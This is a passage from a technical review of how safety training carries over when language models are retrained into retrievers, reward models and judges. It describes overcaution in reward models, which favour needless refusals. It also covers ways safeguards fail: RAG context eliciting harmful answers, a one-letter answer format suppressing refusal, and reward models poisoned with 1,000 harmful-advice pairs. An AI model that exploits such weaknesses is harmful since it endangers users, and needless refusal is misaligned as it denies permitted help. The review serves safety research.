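An image generator can learn to work with whatever states its text encoder produces. A search system usually compares vectors by cosine similarity, so developers who want better results retrain the language model itself into a retriever, an embedding model used for search. The parent chat model's refusal training affects search results only if it survives this retraining and changes which documents rank highest.

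### Contrastive training

The main step is contrastive training on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (2024) describes how this training moves the embeddings of matching texts closer together and those of non-matching texts further apart. The non-matching texts can be random or "hard negatives", which look relevant but are not.

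For a query $q$ with the matching document $d^+$, the usual loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(e_q, e_{d^+})/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(e_q, e_{d_j})/\tau)},$$

where the sum covers the matching document and all the others, and $\tau$ is a small constant. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$ and the query has a similarity of 0.7 to the matching passage and of 0.5 and 0.2 to two others. The three exponentials are about 1,097, 148 and 7, so the match has 88% of the total and the loss is 0.13. If training raises the first similarity to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.4, the share becomes 98% and the loss falls to 0.02.

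This formula doesn't reward declining a harmful query. Suppose the query asks how to make a weapon and the matching passage explains it. A retriever that "declined" by giving all three passages the same similarity would have a loss of $\log 3$, or 1.10, so training would push it to rank the instructions first. If the training data contain no such pairs, the loss doesn't penalise declining directly, but a retriever that has learned to match questions with answers can probably do so for harmful questions too.

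### Six retrievers and 520 harmful queries

The main test of harmful retrieval is the 2025 study by BehnamGhader and colleagues. They had the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct write a document answering each of 520 harmful requests, covering areas such as cybercrime, weapons and harassment. They split these documents into 1,796 short passages, mixed them with passages from English Wikipedia, and measured how often six retrievers ranked the right passage first. For comparison, they tested the retrievers on ordinary questions from NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA.

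| Retriever | Safety-trained parent? | Harmful: right passage first | Harmful: right passage in top five | NaturalQuestions: first | TriviaQA: first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | No | 15.96% | 34.42% | 44.52% | 53.12% |
| Contriever | No | 50.19% | 71.92% | 40.58% | 53.09% |
| LLM2Vec | Yes | 61.35% | 81.92% | 50.91% | 66.62% |
| Promptriever | Yes | 49.23% | 78.08% | 50.22% | 66.83% |
| NV-Embed | No | 59.04% | 78.46% | 59.61% | 72.29% |
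| BGE-en-icl | No | 52.69% | 78.46% | 62.66% | 74.65% |

Four of the six retrievers use a large language model, and two of those, LLM2Vec and Promptriever, start from the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other two, DPR and Contriever, are older and do not use one. The study concludes that the safety training "transfers poorly to retrieval".

The scores show no obvious protection from safety training in the parent model. LLM2Vec and Promptriever, which share a safety-trained parent, ranked the right harmful passage first for 55.3% of queries on average, compared with 55.9% for NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl. But LLM2Vec and Promptriever differ by 12 points despite having the same parent, so choices made in the embedding training can matter a lot. With two retrievers in each group, these choices could easily hide a modest effect of safety training. NV-Embed, for example, has a different parent,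 Mistral 7B, and its own pooling layer, according to *NV-Embed* (2024).

The high scores may also reflect general retrieval ability. BehnamGhader and colleagues report that performance on harmful and ordinary queries is strongly correlated. The first-place scores above give correlations of 0.48 for NaturalQuestions and 0.66 for TriviaQA, and both fall below 0.4 without DPR. Contriever was no better than DPR on ordinary questions but found the right harmful passage three times as often.

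A later paper from the same research group provides cleaner evidence on skill. *LLM2Vec-Gen* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026) applied the LLM2Vec method to Qwen3 models of different sizes. Although all of them had chat training, the larger models were better at both ordinary and harmful retrieval. From the 1.7-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion one, the ordinary retrieval score rose from 34.9 to 42.7, and the share of harmful queries with the right passage in the top five rose from 46.7% to 54.2%.

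The harmful passages also differ from most of what a real search would find. A language model wrote each one as a direct answer to its query, and retrievers may favour machine-written text, according to the 2025 study. The benign part of the collection probably contains few step-by-step instructions, which would make the harmful passages stand out. LLM2Vec ranked a harmful passage first for 99.04% of harmful queries, though often not the one written for that query. Scores for harmful queries and ordinary questions are not directly comparable, because any passage containing the answer counted as correct for ordinary questions.

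The study therefore shows that building on a safety-trained model does not prevent harmful retrieval. It can't show whether safety training reduced harmful retrieval a little, increased it or had no effect. A matched comparison could use the same three models as the test proposed for text encoders (base, chat and refusal-removed), all with the same contrastive data and pooling. The passages should come from real documents, and each harmful query needs a harmless one on a similar topic. If $H$ is the share of harmful queries with the right passage first and $B$ is the share for harmless ones, the quantity of interest is

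$$(H_{\text{chat}} - H_{\text{base}}) - (B_{\text{chat}} - B_{\text{base}}).$$

A negative value would mean chat training made the retriever worse at harmful queries in particular. With 520 queries, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so detecting a small effect would probably take more queries.

### Embedding the likely reply

Refusal training targets a model's reply, but an ordinary embedding represents the query. *LLM2Vec-Gen* tries to make the embedding represent what the chat model would probably reply. It keeps the chat model's weights frozen, appends ten trainable tokens to the query, runs the model once, and converts the states of those tokens into a vector $\hat{e}_q$.

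To train the tokens, the researchers had a chat model answer 160,000 questions and embedded each answer with an LLM2Vec model, giving $e_r$. Training minimises $\lVert e_r - \hat{e}_q \rVert^2$, along with a second loss that makes the answer recoverable from the tokens' states. If the model would refuse a harmful query, the query's vector should move towards the refusal and away from the harmful document.

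| Qwen3 model | Right harmful passage in top five, LLM2Vec → LLM2Vec-Gen | Ordinary retrieval score, LLM2Vec → LLM2Vec-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 46.7% → 36.2% | 34.9 → 38.3 |
| 4B | 50.8% → 42.5% | 41.1 → 39.8 |
| 8B | 54.2% → 45.0% | 42.7 → 43.3 |

Harmful retrieval fell in all three models, while ordinary retrieval improved in two of them, so a general loss of skill can't explain the drop. This is good evidence that the readout matters, since each pair shared the same parent model weights. The comparison doesn't test refusal training itself, which would require a parent model without that training.

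A further experiment suggests that the protection comes from the replies used in training. When trained on replies from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the 4B version generally retrieved more harmful passages than the ordinary LLM2Vec model. A developer could therefore apply this method to a safety-trained parent and still get a less safe retriever.

The remaining harmful retrieval may occur because the refusals mention the topic of the request. A refusal to explain fraud, for example, may still have an embedding close to that of a document about fraud. Because they mentioned these topics, refusals decoded from the embeddings of 100 harmful queries differed from one another even more than the queries did, which shows that the method doesn't map every harmful query to the same point.

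### Retrievers trained for safety

Contrastive training can teach a retriever to avoid harmful material if developers choose the pairs for that purpose. SafeCLIP, the safety-trained version of CLIP, uses the loss above but matches unsafe images with safe captions and unsafe captions with safe images. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant that redirects each unsafe item to the most similar safe one available. They compared both with the original CLIP and with a control fine-tuned only on safe material, without redirection.

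| Model | Unsafe text queries that retrieved nude images | Ordinary text-to-image search, ViSU | Ordinary text-to-image search, NSFWCaps | Image classification without task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.6% | 36.8 | 69.6 | 74.3 |
| CLIP, safe data only | 97.0% | 54.5 | 78.9 | 67.3 |
| SafeCLIP | 43.1% | 49.1 | 76.6 | 52.2 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 27.0% | 52.0 | 81.8 | 60.2 |

SafeCLIP scores 12 points higher than CLIP on ordinary ViSU search, but a control fine-tuned only on safe pairs from the same dataset does better still. SafeCLIP falls 5.4 points below this control and SafeR-CLIP 2.5 points below. On NSFWCaps, SafeR-CLIP beats the control. Classification suffers much more. SafeCLIP loses 22 points, though the control also loses 7, so redirection did not cause those 7. Fine-tuning on safe data alone hardly reduced harmful retrieval, so redirection must account for most of the improvement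 there.

ShieldCLIP's rate of harmful top results for unsafe text queries was 3.5%. SafeCLIP's rate was 34.9% when Poppi and colleagues trained it on the same new data, so the data alone does not explain ShieldCLIP's lower rate.

Testing only text queries or only image queries can be very misleading. A version of ShieldCLIP trained with a simpler loss never ranked a harmful image first for an unsafe text query, but it ranked a harmful caption first for every unsafe image. In ShieldCLIP's evaluation on three collections of real photographs, SafeR-CLIP's harmful rate was 0% for text queries but 53% to 70% for image queries. Yousaf and colleagues had reported 3% to 19% for image queries from the same collections. The two evaluations drew their unsafe captions from different datasets, so a low rate on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

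As in image generators, then, a safeguard can work in a retriever when its training targets the vectors that the system uses.

### Harmful passages and the model that reads them

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chat model uses the retrieved documents to write an answer. In their 2025 study, BehnamGhader and colleagues gave three chat models up to ten passages that NV-Embed had retrieved for each harmful request. More passages led to more harmful responses from all three models. With ten passages, the safety classifier LlamaGuard flagged 67.12% of the responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even though this model was trained to refuse harmful requests.

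A safety-trained chat model does not reliably protect a system when an earlier component supplies harmful material. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) suggests that the task is part of the problem, because an instruction to combine information from documents doesn't match the model's safety training. A model's low rate of harmful answers to standalone questions is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a search system.

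The 67% figure does not measure how much a user would gain, since anyone with access to NV-Embed could read the passages directly. The passages were also unusually harmful, because the researchers commissioned them for the test.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) avoided artificial passages by writing harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. They chose the documents themselves to separate the chat model's behaviour from the quality of the retriever. The table shows how often five models gave the correct answer to 346 such questions.

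| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Correct answers are not always harmful, but safety classifiers also judged responses unsafe most often when the documents included the answer. All five models were safer with random documents than with none. Much of that apparent safety came from models reporting that the documents lacked the information, rather than from unwillingness to help.

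Earlier work put more weight on the mere presence of documents. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) attributes the decline in safety mainly to a change in behaviour when retrieved text is present, rather than to retrieval accuracy. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, unsafe responses from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% without retrieval to 7.9% with documents that were themselves safe. The results with random documents are evidence against a general effect of longer prompts, but related documents seem to have an effect in some models. Qwen-2.5-7B gave more unsafe responses with documents that were on topic but lacked the answer than with no documents. In one case, its response stated that the information was missing but then supplied it.

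The effect of a safer retriever on the whole system depends on both components. If the retriever finds the harmful answer with probability $r$, and the chat model gives that answer with probability $a$ when it has the document and $b$ when it doesn't, the overall rate is

$$ra + (1-r)b.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $a$ is 0.413 and $b$ is 0.043 with other documents on the topic. Reducing $r$ from 0.542 to 0.450, as LLM2Vec-Gen did with the 8B model, would lower the overall rate from about 24% to 21%. This calculation is only illustrative because it combines numbers from different benchmarks, but it suggests that a modestly better retriever would not make up for a chat model that readily uses harmful documents.

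### Whether a retriever should refuse

A retriever arguably shouldn't refuse at all. *SafeSearch: Automated Red-Teaming of LLM-Based Search Agents* (2025) notes that search services such as Google rely heavily on topical relevance. Whether someone should see a document often depends on who they are and what they want it for, but an embedding model receives only the text. A content moderator looking for bomb-making instructions to delete could type the same query as someone who wants to follow them. Relevant documents can also oppose the harmful behaviour, which is why *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) rates web pages separately for relevance and stance.

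A retriever also has no natural way to signal a refusal. It ranks whatever documents it has, so a safety-trained retriever may return something other than what the user searched for, without warning. In one example from SafeCLIP's training data, the safe counterpart of a caption about a gun near a child is a caption about a cake. A moderator searching for pictures of children near guns would get poor results without knowing why.

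On this view, access rules should determine which documents a user can search, filters should remove dangerous documents or block queries, and the final model should control what is written. Filters can use the embeddings, which often separate harmful from harmless text quite well. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) classifies prompts from their embeddings and reports that more than 93% of the prompts its best classifiers flagged were harmful (precision above 0.93). It also reports that harmful prompts are harder to detect when they are framed to sound harmless. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) uses a similar approach for unsafe prompts in Arabic. Unlike a retriever with altered rankings, a separate filter can show the user that it has blocked a query, and developers can adjust the filter without retraining the retriever.

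A filter's precision may be lower in real searches than in a test, because harmful queries are rarer. Suppose a filter catches 93% of harmful queries and wrongly flags 7% of harmless ones. Its precision is 0.93 when the two are equally common, but if only one query in a thousand is harmful, nearly 99 of every 100 flagged queries would be harmless. Filtering can also make results less relevant. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) found this when it added a rule-based filter to a system that searches for software tools for AI agents, although the filter substantially reduced exposure to risky tools.

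The other safeguards also have weaknesses. Filtering the documents would be hard because even Wikipedia contains answers to hundreds of harmful questions, and the experiments with retrieved passages show that the final model can't be relied on as a safeguard without further training. *SafeSearch: Do Not Trade Safety for Utility in LLM Search Agents* (2025) found that models with search tools produced harmful output up to twice as often as the same models without them. It proposes training the model that uses the search tool, with rewards for safe, helpful answers and for safe search queries. Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend combining several measures, including curated documents and filters on queries, retrieved documents and answers.

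BehnamGhader and colleagues would still like retrievers that cannot serve malicious requests but remain good at ordinary search. That seems sensible for a service with a narrow purpose, such as an image search for children, and ShieldCLIP suggests it is at least partly achievable. For general text search, there is a stronger case for ranking by relevance and leaving refusals to other parts of the system, particularly since the 8B version of LLM2Vec-Gen still placed the right harmful passage in the top five for 45% of harmful queries. But this only works if the system has those other safeguards, and a developer can't count the refusal training of the retriever's parent model as one of them.

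## Controlled comparisons of reward models

Developers retrain language models into reward models as well as retrievers. A flaw in one reward model can spread to every chat model trained on its scores. Controlled comparisons are still missing for retrievers, but researchers have run them for reward models by giving different language models the same further training and comparing the resulting reward models.

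### Training on ranked pairs

To make a reward model, developers replace the language model's word-prediction matrix with a scoring vector $w$ and train on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the two scores, $r_1$ and $r_2$, into a probability that the first response is better:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1) + \exp(r_2)} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

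Training minimises $-\log P$ for the response labelled better. If that response scores 1.5 and the other scores 0.5, the gap of 1 gives a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31. Widening the gap to 3 raises the probability to 95% and lowers the loss to 0.05. Swapping the original scores gives a loss of 1.31.

The training loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The loss also applies only to the responses in the training pairs. How a reward model scores other responses depends on how it generalises, which depends partly on the hidden states it started with.

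Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. They train a chat model to write responses that score highly, or they have a chat model write several responses and keep the one with the top score, which is called best-of-N sampling.

The starting model's refusal training can affect the score only if it leaves traces in the hidden states that $w$ picks up. To test whether it does, researchers have to train reward models from different starting models on the same ranked pairs.

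### Values from the starting model

The most detailed study of this kind is Christian, Thompson and colleagues' *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). It examined ten leading open reward models, four built from Google's Gemma 2 and six from Meta's Llama 3 family. In the study's method, exhaustive token search, a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This identifies the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers with certainty. In earlier work, the researchers had noticed that a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

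They measured the difference with word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals ("success", "skills") and communion covers relationships ("love", "friends"). They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save compute, they scored only nouns from the lists in this comparison. They compared ranks because different reward models' raw scores are not on a common scale.

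Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. The Llama-based models favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based models, since their ten top-scoring tokens included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

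These ten models differ in more than their starting point. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore also checked the language models themselves and found the same pattern in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the words. It appeared in both the pretrained and chat versions, so it was there before any chat training.

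They also worked out what reward would turn one language model into the other. Training a model $\pi_1$ on a reward $r$, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour, ideally produces

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, \exp(\beta\, r(x,y)),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. Up to scale and a constant, the implied reward is therefore $\log \pi_2 - \log \pi_1$. This can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.5 in Llama and 0.1 in Gemma then scores $0.3 \times \log 5 = 0.48$, while one with probabilities of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$ scores almost zero. Going from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score in the whole vocabulary, and "Love" the second lowest, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all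 21 pairings of larger and smaller chat models from the two families.

### How much preference data it takes

In the controlled part of their study, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, and then levelled off without closing. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, the amount of data affected the gap, but its source had little effect. They estimate that mitigating the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more.

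Differences between other reward models were more persistent. A reward model built from Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the other two after training on 106,000 pairs. The researchers also tested reward models by Yang and colleagues (2024), which keep the word-prediction matrix and add a penalty that preserves the model's ability to write text. The Gemma and Llama versions still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs. Keeping the matrix may also have preserved the original models' values, but no experiment has isolated that cause.

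These results are good evidence that something in a language model's hidden states survives when its output layer is replaced. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a preference for freedom over love isn't a safeguard and the answers were single words. The inherited values also date from pretraining, whereas developers add refusal later and with far less data, so refusal could be easier to overwrite.

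The starting model also affects which texts a reward model scores highly. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models score responses from eight chat models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked text from their own starting model or its relatives somewhat higher than other reward models did, regardless of their preference data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues also found that five high-quality reward models were biased towards the styles of particular models. If a chat model refuses in a characteristic way, a reward model built from it might score that kind of refusal a little higher, though neither study tested this.

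### Base and chat versions as starting points

Two studies come closer to testing refusal training because they built reward models from both the pretrained (base) and chat versions of the same language model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) used the small HelpSteer2 dataset, which rates responses on qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Malik and colleagues combined two larger datasets with about 350,000 pairs in total.

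The table shows accuracy on the safety part of each study's benchmark. Tulu 3 is an openly documented chat model built from Llama-3.1-8B, and its developers released a version from each of the three stages of chat training. The model first imitates example replies, then learns from ranked replies, and finally gets rewards for answers that a program can check.

| Starting model | RewardBench Safety, Ahrabian and colleagues | RewardBench 2 Safety, Malik and colleagues |
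|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 64.7 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after example replies | 84.9 | 89.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after ranked replies | 82.3 | 86.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 83.5 | 86.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.6 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | not in this comparison | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | not in this comparison | 79.8 |

In the Llama family, reward models built on chat versions always had higher safety scores than those built on the corresponding base versions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct led its base version by 20 points in the first study and 7 in the second. The studies used different benchmarks, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but the pattern fits the idea that the starting model matters most when the preference dataset is small and contains little about safety.

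Ahrabian and colleagues attribute the gain to the many safety examples in chat training. But accuracy also rose on their "Chat Hard" category, which consists of difficult comparisons between ordinary responses. It went from 53.7 to 68.2 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to 70.8 with the first Tulu version. Much of the safety gain could therefore come from a better general ability to judge responses. Refusal training was only one part of chat training, and neither study removed it on its own.

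For Qwen, by contrast, the chat version scored 3.3 points below the base version, which is about the margin of error for a test with 450 prompts. The length of training can change the score by more than this. When Malik and colleagues trained a reward model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one of their two collections, its safety score was 88.0 after one pass through the data and 78.4 after two. For each starting model, they reported the run with the best overall average, so the reported safety score depended partly on that choice.

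No published study seems to have compared a reward model built from a chat model with one built from the same chat model after refusal was removed, so the effect of refusal training on reward models is unknown. Existing results show only that chat training as a whole helped in one model family and had no clear benefit in another. The missing experiment would take fairly little compute, since Ahrabian and colleagues used about 4,500 GPU hours to study 40 models. It should include a run with no safety-related pairs, because such pairs can teach a reward model to favour refusals whichever model it was built from.

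### Whether refusals score too highly

Even a clear gain in the safety score would not show what the reward model had inherited. The model might be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might score refusals higher for all requests.

RewardBench 2 cannot separate a reward model's ability to judge safety from a general preference for refusals. Each of its safety questions offers three responses that comply with the request and one that doesn't, usually a refusal, and the noncompliant response is always correct. For example, when the request is for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, the correct response is the one that declines. A reward model that always gave the noncompliant response the top score would get 100% on these questions.

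The original RewardBench is better in this respect, because about a third of its safety questions are harmless requests that sound dangerous, for which the helpful answer should score higher. A reward model that always favoured refusals would get only about 66%, so the chat-based models, which scored 82 to 85, can't be favouring refusals indiscriminately. They could still have a milder bias towards refusing, but Ahrabian and colleagues report only the total safety score, which wouldn't reveal it.

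*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) reports separate scores for harmless requests. Two open Llama-based reward models ranked the helpful answer first for 97.2% and 89.6% of these requests, so they seldom favoured an unnecessary refusal. They scored lower, at 67.6% and 61.8%, on DoNotAnswer, a set of requests that a model should decline. Retraining with the paper's safety method raised the DoNotAnswer scores to 79.4% and 70.6% but lowered the scores on harmless requests to 94.0% and 85.4%. In another test, making four passes through the training data instead of one lowered the score on harmless requests from 94.0% to 90.0% and did not improve overall safety. Preference training can therefore by itself make a reward model favour refusals too much, and a fair test of what a reward model inherits from its original language model would have to hold that training constant.

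In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how six reward models score five ways of responding, from flat refusal to full compliance, to requests that could be innocent or malicious. The reward models undervalued partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details, and often reinforced refusals, with or without an explanation. In a study with 480 participants, partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Participants liked full compliance best even when their assigned motive was malicious, so user preferences are not a reliable guide to safety. Still, training a chat model on these reward scores would do little to encourage partial compliance. The study did not include matched base versions of the reward models, so the scoring pattern could come from the starting models, the preference data or both.

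### Reward models that favour harmful advice

A reward model with sound preferences may lose them, for instance when someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested how easily this happens by looking for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow area makes a model behave badly in others. Earlier work had found this effect in language models.

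The experiment used two strong open reward models, one built from Llama-3.1-8B and one from Qwen3-8B, which their developers had trained on 26 million preference pairs. Each was then fine-tuned on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice with the harmful response labelled better. The harmful advice was calm and plausible. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The harmful response says a trip to the emergency department is usually unnecessary, while the sound one says a doctor needs to see the child that day.

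A different language model wrote the 799 new test pairs, which covered eight areas, so that the reward models couldn't succeed by recognising the style of the training pairs. Before fine-tuning, neither reward model scored the harmful response higher in any pair. Averaged over the seven areas outside its training area, the Llama-based model did so in 86.0% of pairs after fine-tuning on medical advice and in 97.3% after fine-tuning on financial advice. The medical version ranged from 55% for relationship advice to 100% for home safety.

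As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the same reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was labelled as better. The model then scored harmful advice higher in 9.5% of the test pairs, or 19.4% when they updated all the weights instead of a small set of added ones. The control is imperfect because the polite responses were also longer, vaguer and more hedged. But the fine-tuning procedure was the same, so most of the reversal must come from the harmful content.

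The preference for harmful responses was weaker on questions less similar to the training material. On eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the Llama-based reward model favoured the harmful response in 16.9% of pairs after medical training and 36.9% after financial training, compared with 0.1% for the control.

### How the preference reversed

The score is the product of two lengths and a cosine, $r = \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the final state $h$ and the scoring vector $w$. The score is positive when $\alpha$ is less than 90 degrees. Fine-tuning hardly changed $w$ or the lengths of the states, so the reversal must come from the angles. For the Llama-based model, Puri and Prakash report lengths of about 0.99 for $w$ and 145 for $h$. With these lengths, the average scores are as follows.

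| Version | Angle to $w$, sound advice | Angle to $w$, harmful advice | Average score, sound | Average score, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Medical fine-tuning | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Financial fine-tuning | 90.3° | 88.9° | −0.8 | 2.8 |

The states for sound and harmful advice moved close together, and the gap between their scores shrank from 37 points to about 3. The gap shrank just as much in the control, so narrow fine-tuning causes this whatever the content. In the harmful versions only, the two groups also swapped sides by about one degree, which was enough to reverse the order of their scores once the gap was so small. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the states had already moved together but the order had not reversed. Puri and Prakash did not test whether the order could have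 reversed if the states had not moved together.

The change was largely confined to the final state, the only one that $w$ uses. The angle between the final states of a sound and a harmful response fell from 27.6 to about 3.5 degrees. Averaging the states of all the response's tokens, as some embedding models do, gave a smaller drop, from 28.8 to 22.5 degrees. Another component that used those averages might still easily distinguish sound from harmful advice.

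### Comparison with the original language models

Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than the language models they came from. They trained those language models on the same 1,000 pairs in two ways. After plain fine-tuning on the harmful responses, the models gave misaligned answers to between 1.2% and 8% of open-ended questions, according to a judge model. They gave none in 800 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from both responses in each pair.

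Those percentages can't be compared with the reward model's 86.0% and 97.3%. The reward model chose between two existing responses, so guessing would give 50%, whereas a language model can write anything. It may assign a higher probability to a harmful response than to a sound one and still almost never write either. The questions also differed. On the open-ended questions, which the language models were also given, the reward model's figures were 16.9% and 36.9%, although it was still choosing between given responses.

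The paper also makes a closer comparison, counting how often each language model assigns a higher average log-probability per token to the harmful response in a test pair than to the sound one. The ranges cover medical and financial training.

| Built from | Language model, original | After plain fine-tuning | After DPO | Reward model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8% | 54.2–56.1% | 66.8–71.2% | 87.6–97.6% |
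| Qwen3-8B | 22.5% | 46.3–47.4% | 30.0–30.9% | 91.5–95.7% |

The reward models still changed much more, but this measure has its own bias. The original language models score the harmful response higher in nearly a quarter of pairs without being misaligned, because probability also reflects how ordinary the wording is. The measure also suits the reward models better, since their training acts directly on the score being tested. DPO training instead acts on how much a response's total probability has risen compared with the original model, so testing the DPO models on that quantity would be fairer. The evidence so far suggests that a reward model's ranking is easier to reverse, but it doesn't establish how much more vulnerable reward models are.

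### Benchmark scores and safety preferences

After the harmful fine-tuning, the Llama-based reward model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.8 to 79.0 with financial data and to 78.5 with medical data. Both versions still beat the unmodified Qwen-based model, which scored 77.9. Their safety scores fell further, from 96.3 to 89.8 with financial data and to 85.3 with medical data. But a developer who had never seen the original would have no reason for alarm, because the reward model that Malik and colleagues built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no harmful data, scored 89.6 on safety.

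The benchmark doesn't detect the problem for two reasons. It records only which response ranks first, so it doesn't register the score gap shrinking from 37 points to 3. Its safety questions also compare refusing risky requests with complying with them, while the altered models had learned to favour bad advice in reply to innocent questions. Puri and Prakash point out that this also means the models had learned something narrower than a general preference for harm.

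A developer can't infer a reward model's safety preferences from its starting model or its benchmark score. Values from the starting model can persist through training on 100,000 preference pairs, yet 1,000 pairs aimed at a particular preference can reverse it. The content of the pairs probably explains the difference. Ordinary preference data rarely address whether freedom is better than love, so they do little to change that ranking, whereas all 1,000 harmful pairs pushed the model in the same direction.

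A reward model's benchmark score also predicts its usefulness better in some settings than in others. Malik and colleagues found that scores predicted results well for best-of-N sampling, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, but less well for reinforcement learning. They started from a Tulu model that averaged 54.1 on a set of general tasks. Training it with Tulu-based reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark raised its average to about 60, as long as those reward models had learned from similar prompts. Llama-Instruct-based reward models scored higher on the benchmark, at 69.4 to 72.9, but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. The researchers advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of using the finished reward model directly.

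Nobody has yet trained a chat model on the altered reward models, so we don't know whether their preference for harmful advice would pass to the chat model. It might not, because the score gap is small and the reward model can only reward harmful advice if the chat model writes some. Puri and Prakash cite a 2026 study by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which rewards from a prompted language model did spread misalignment to open models, after a short round of fine-tuning had started the behaviour.

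## Behavioural tests of models used as judges

Unlike a reward model, a judge is often a chat model with no further training. Developers give it a request and another model's response, and ask whether the response is harmful or how good it is. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) distinguish judges that give scores, rank several responses or select the best one. All of these judges still produce tokens, so a judge could refuse, or it could apply the idea of harm it learned in safety training when its instructions define harm differently.

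### Written verdicts and verdict probabilities

In the more common set-up, the judge writes its verdict and a program extracts it from the text. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which tests how chat models respond to requests for help in gaining power, let its judge reason before returning labels. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) gave one of its judges at most 12 tokens to answer "yes" or "no". Either judge could write a refusal instead of a verdict.

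A program can also get a verdict by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the verdict tokens. This always produces a number, even if the model was about to refuse. Suppose the next token is "yes" with probability 0.03, "no" with probability 0.01, and the opening of a refusal with probability 0.9. "Yes" then has 0.75 of the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which looks like a fairly confident verdict. Recording the sum of those two probabilities, here only 0.04, would show that the model was unlikely to give either verdict.

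### Refusal when the answer must be one letter

Restricting the answer format can itself reduce refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested this with WMDP's 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which cover hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and with open versions of the same questions that had the options removed. On the open questions, Llama-3.1-8B refused in about 10% of runs, with ten runs per question, and Qwen3-8B refused in about 1%, with eight runs per question.

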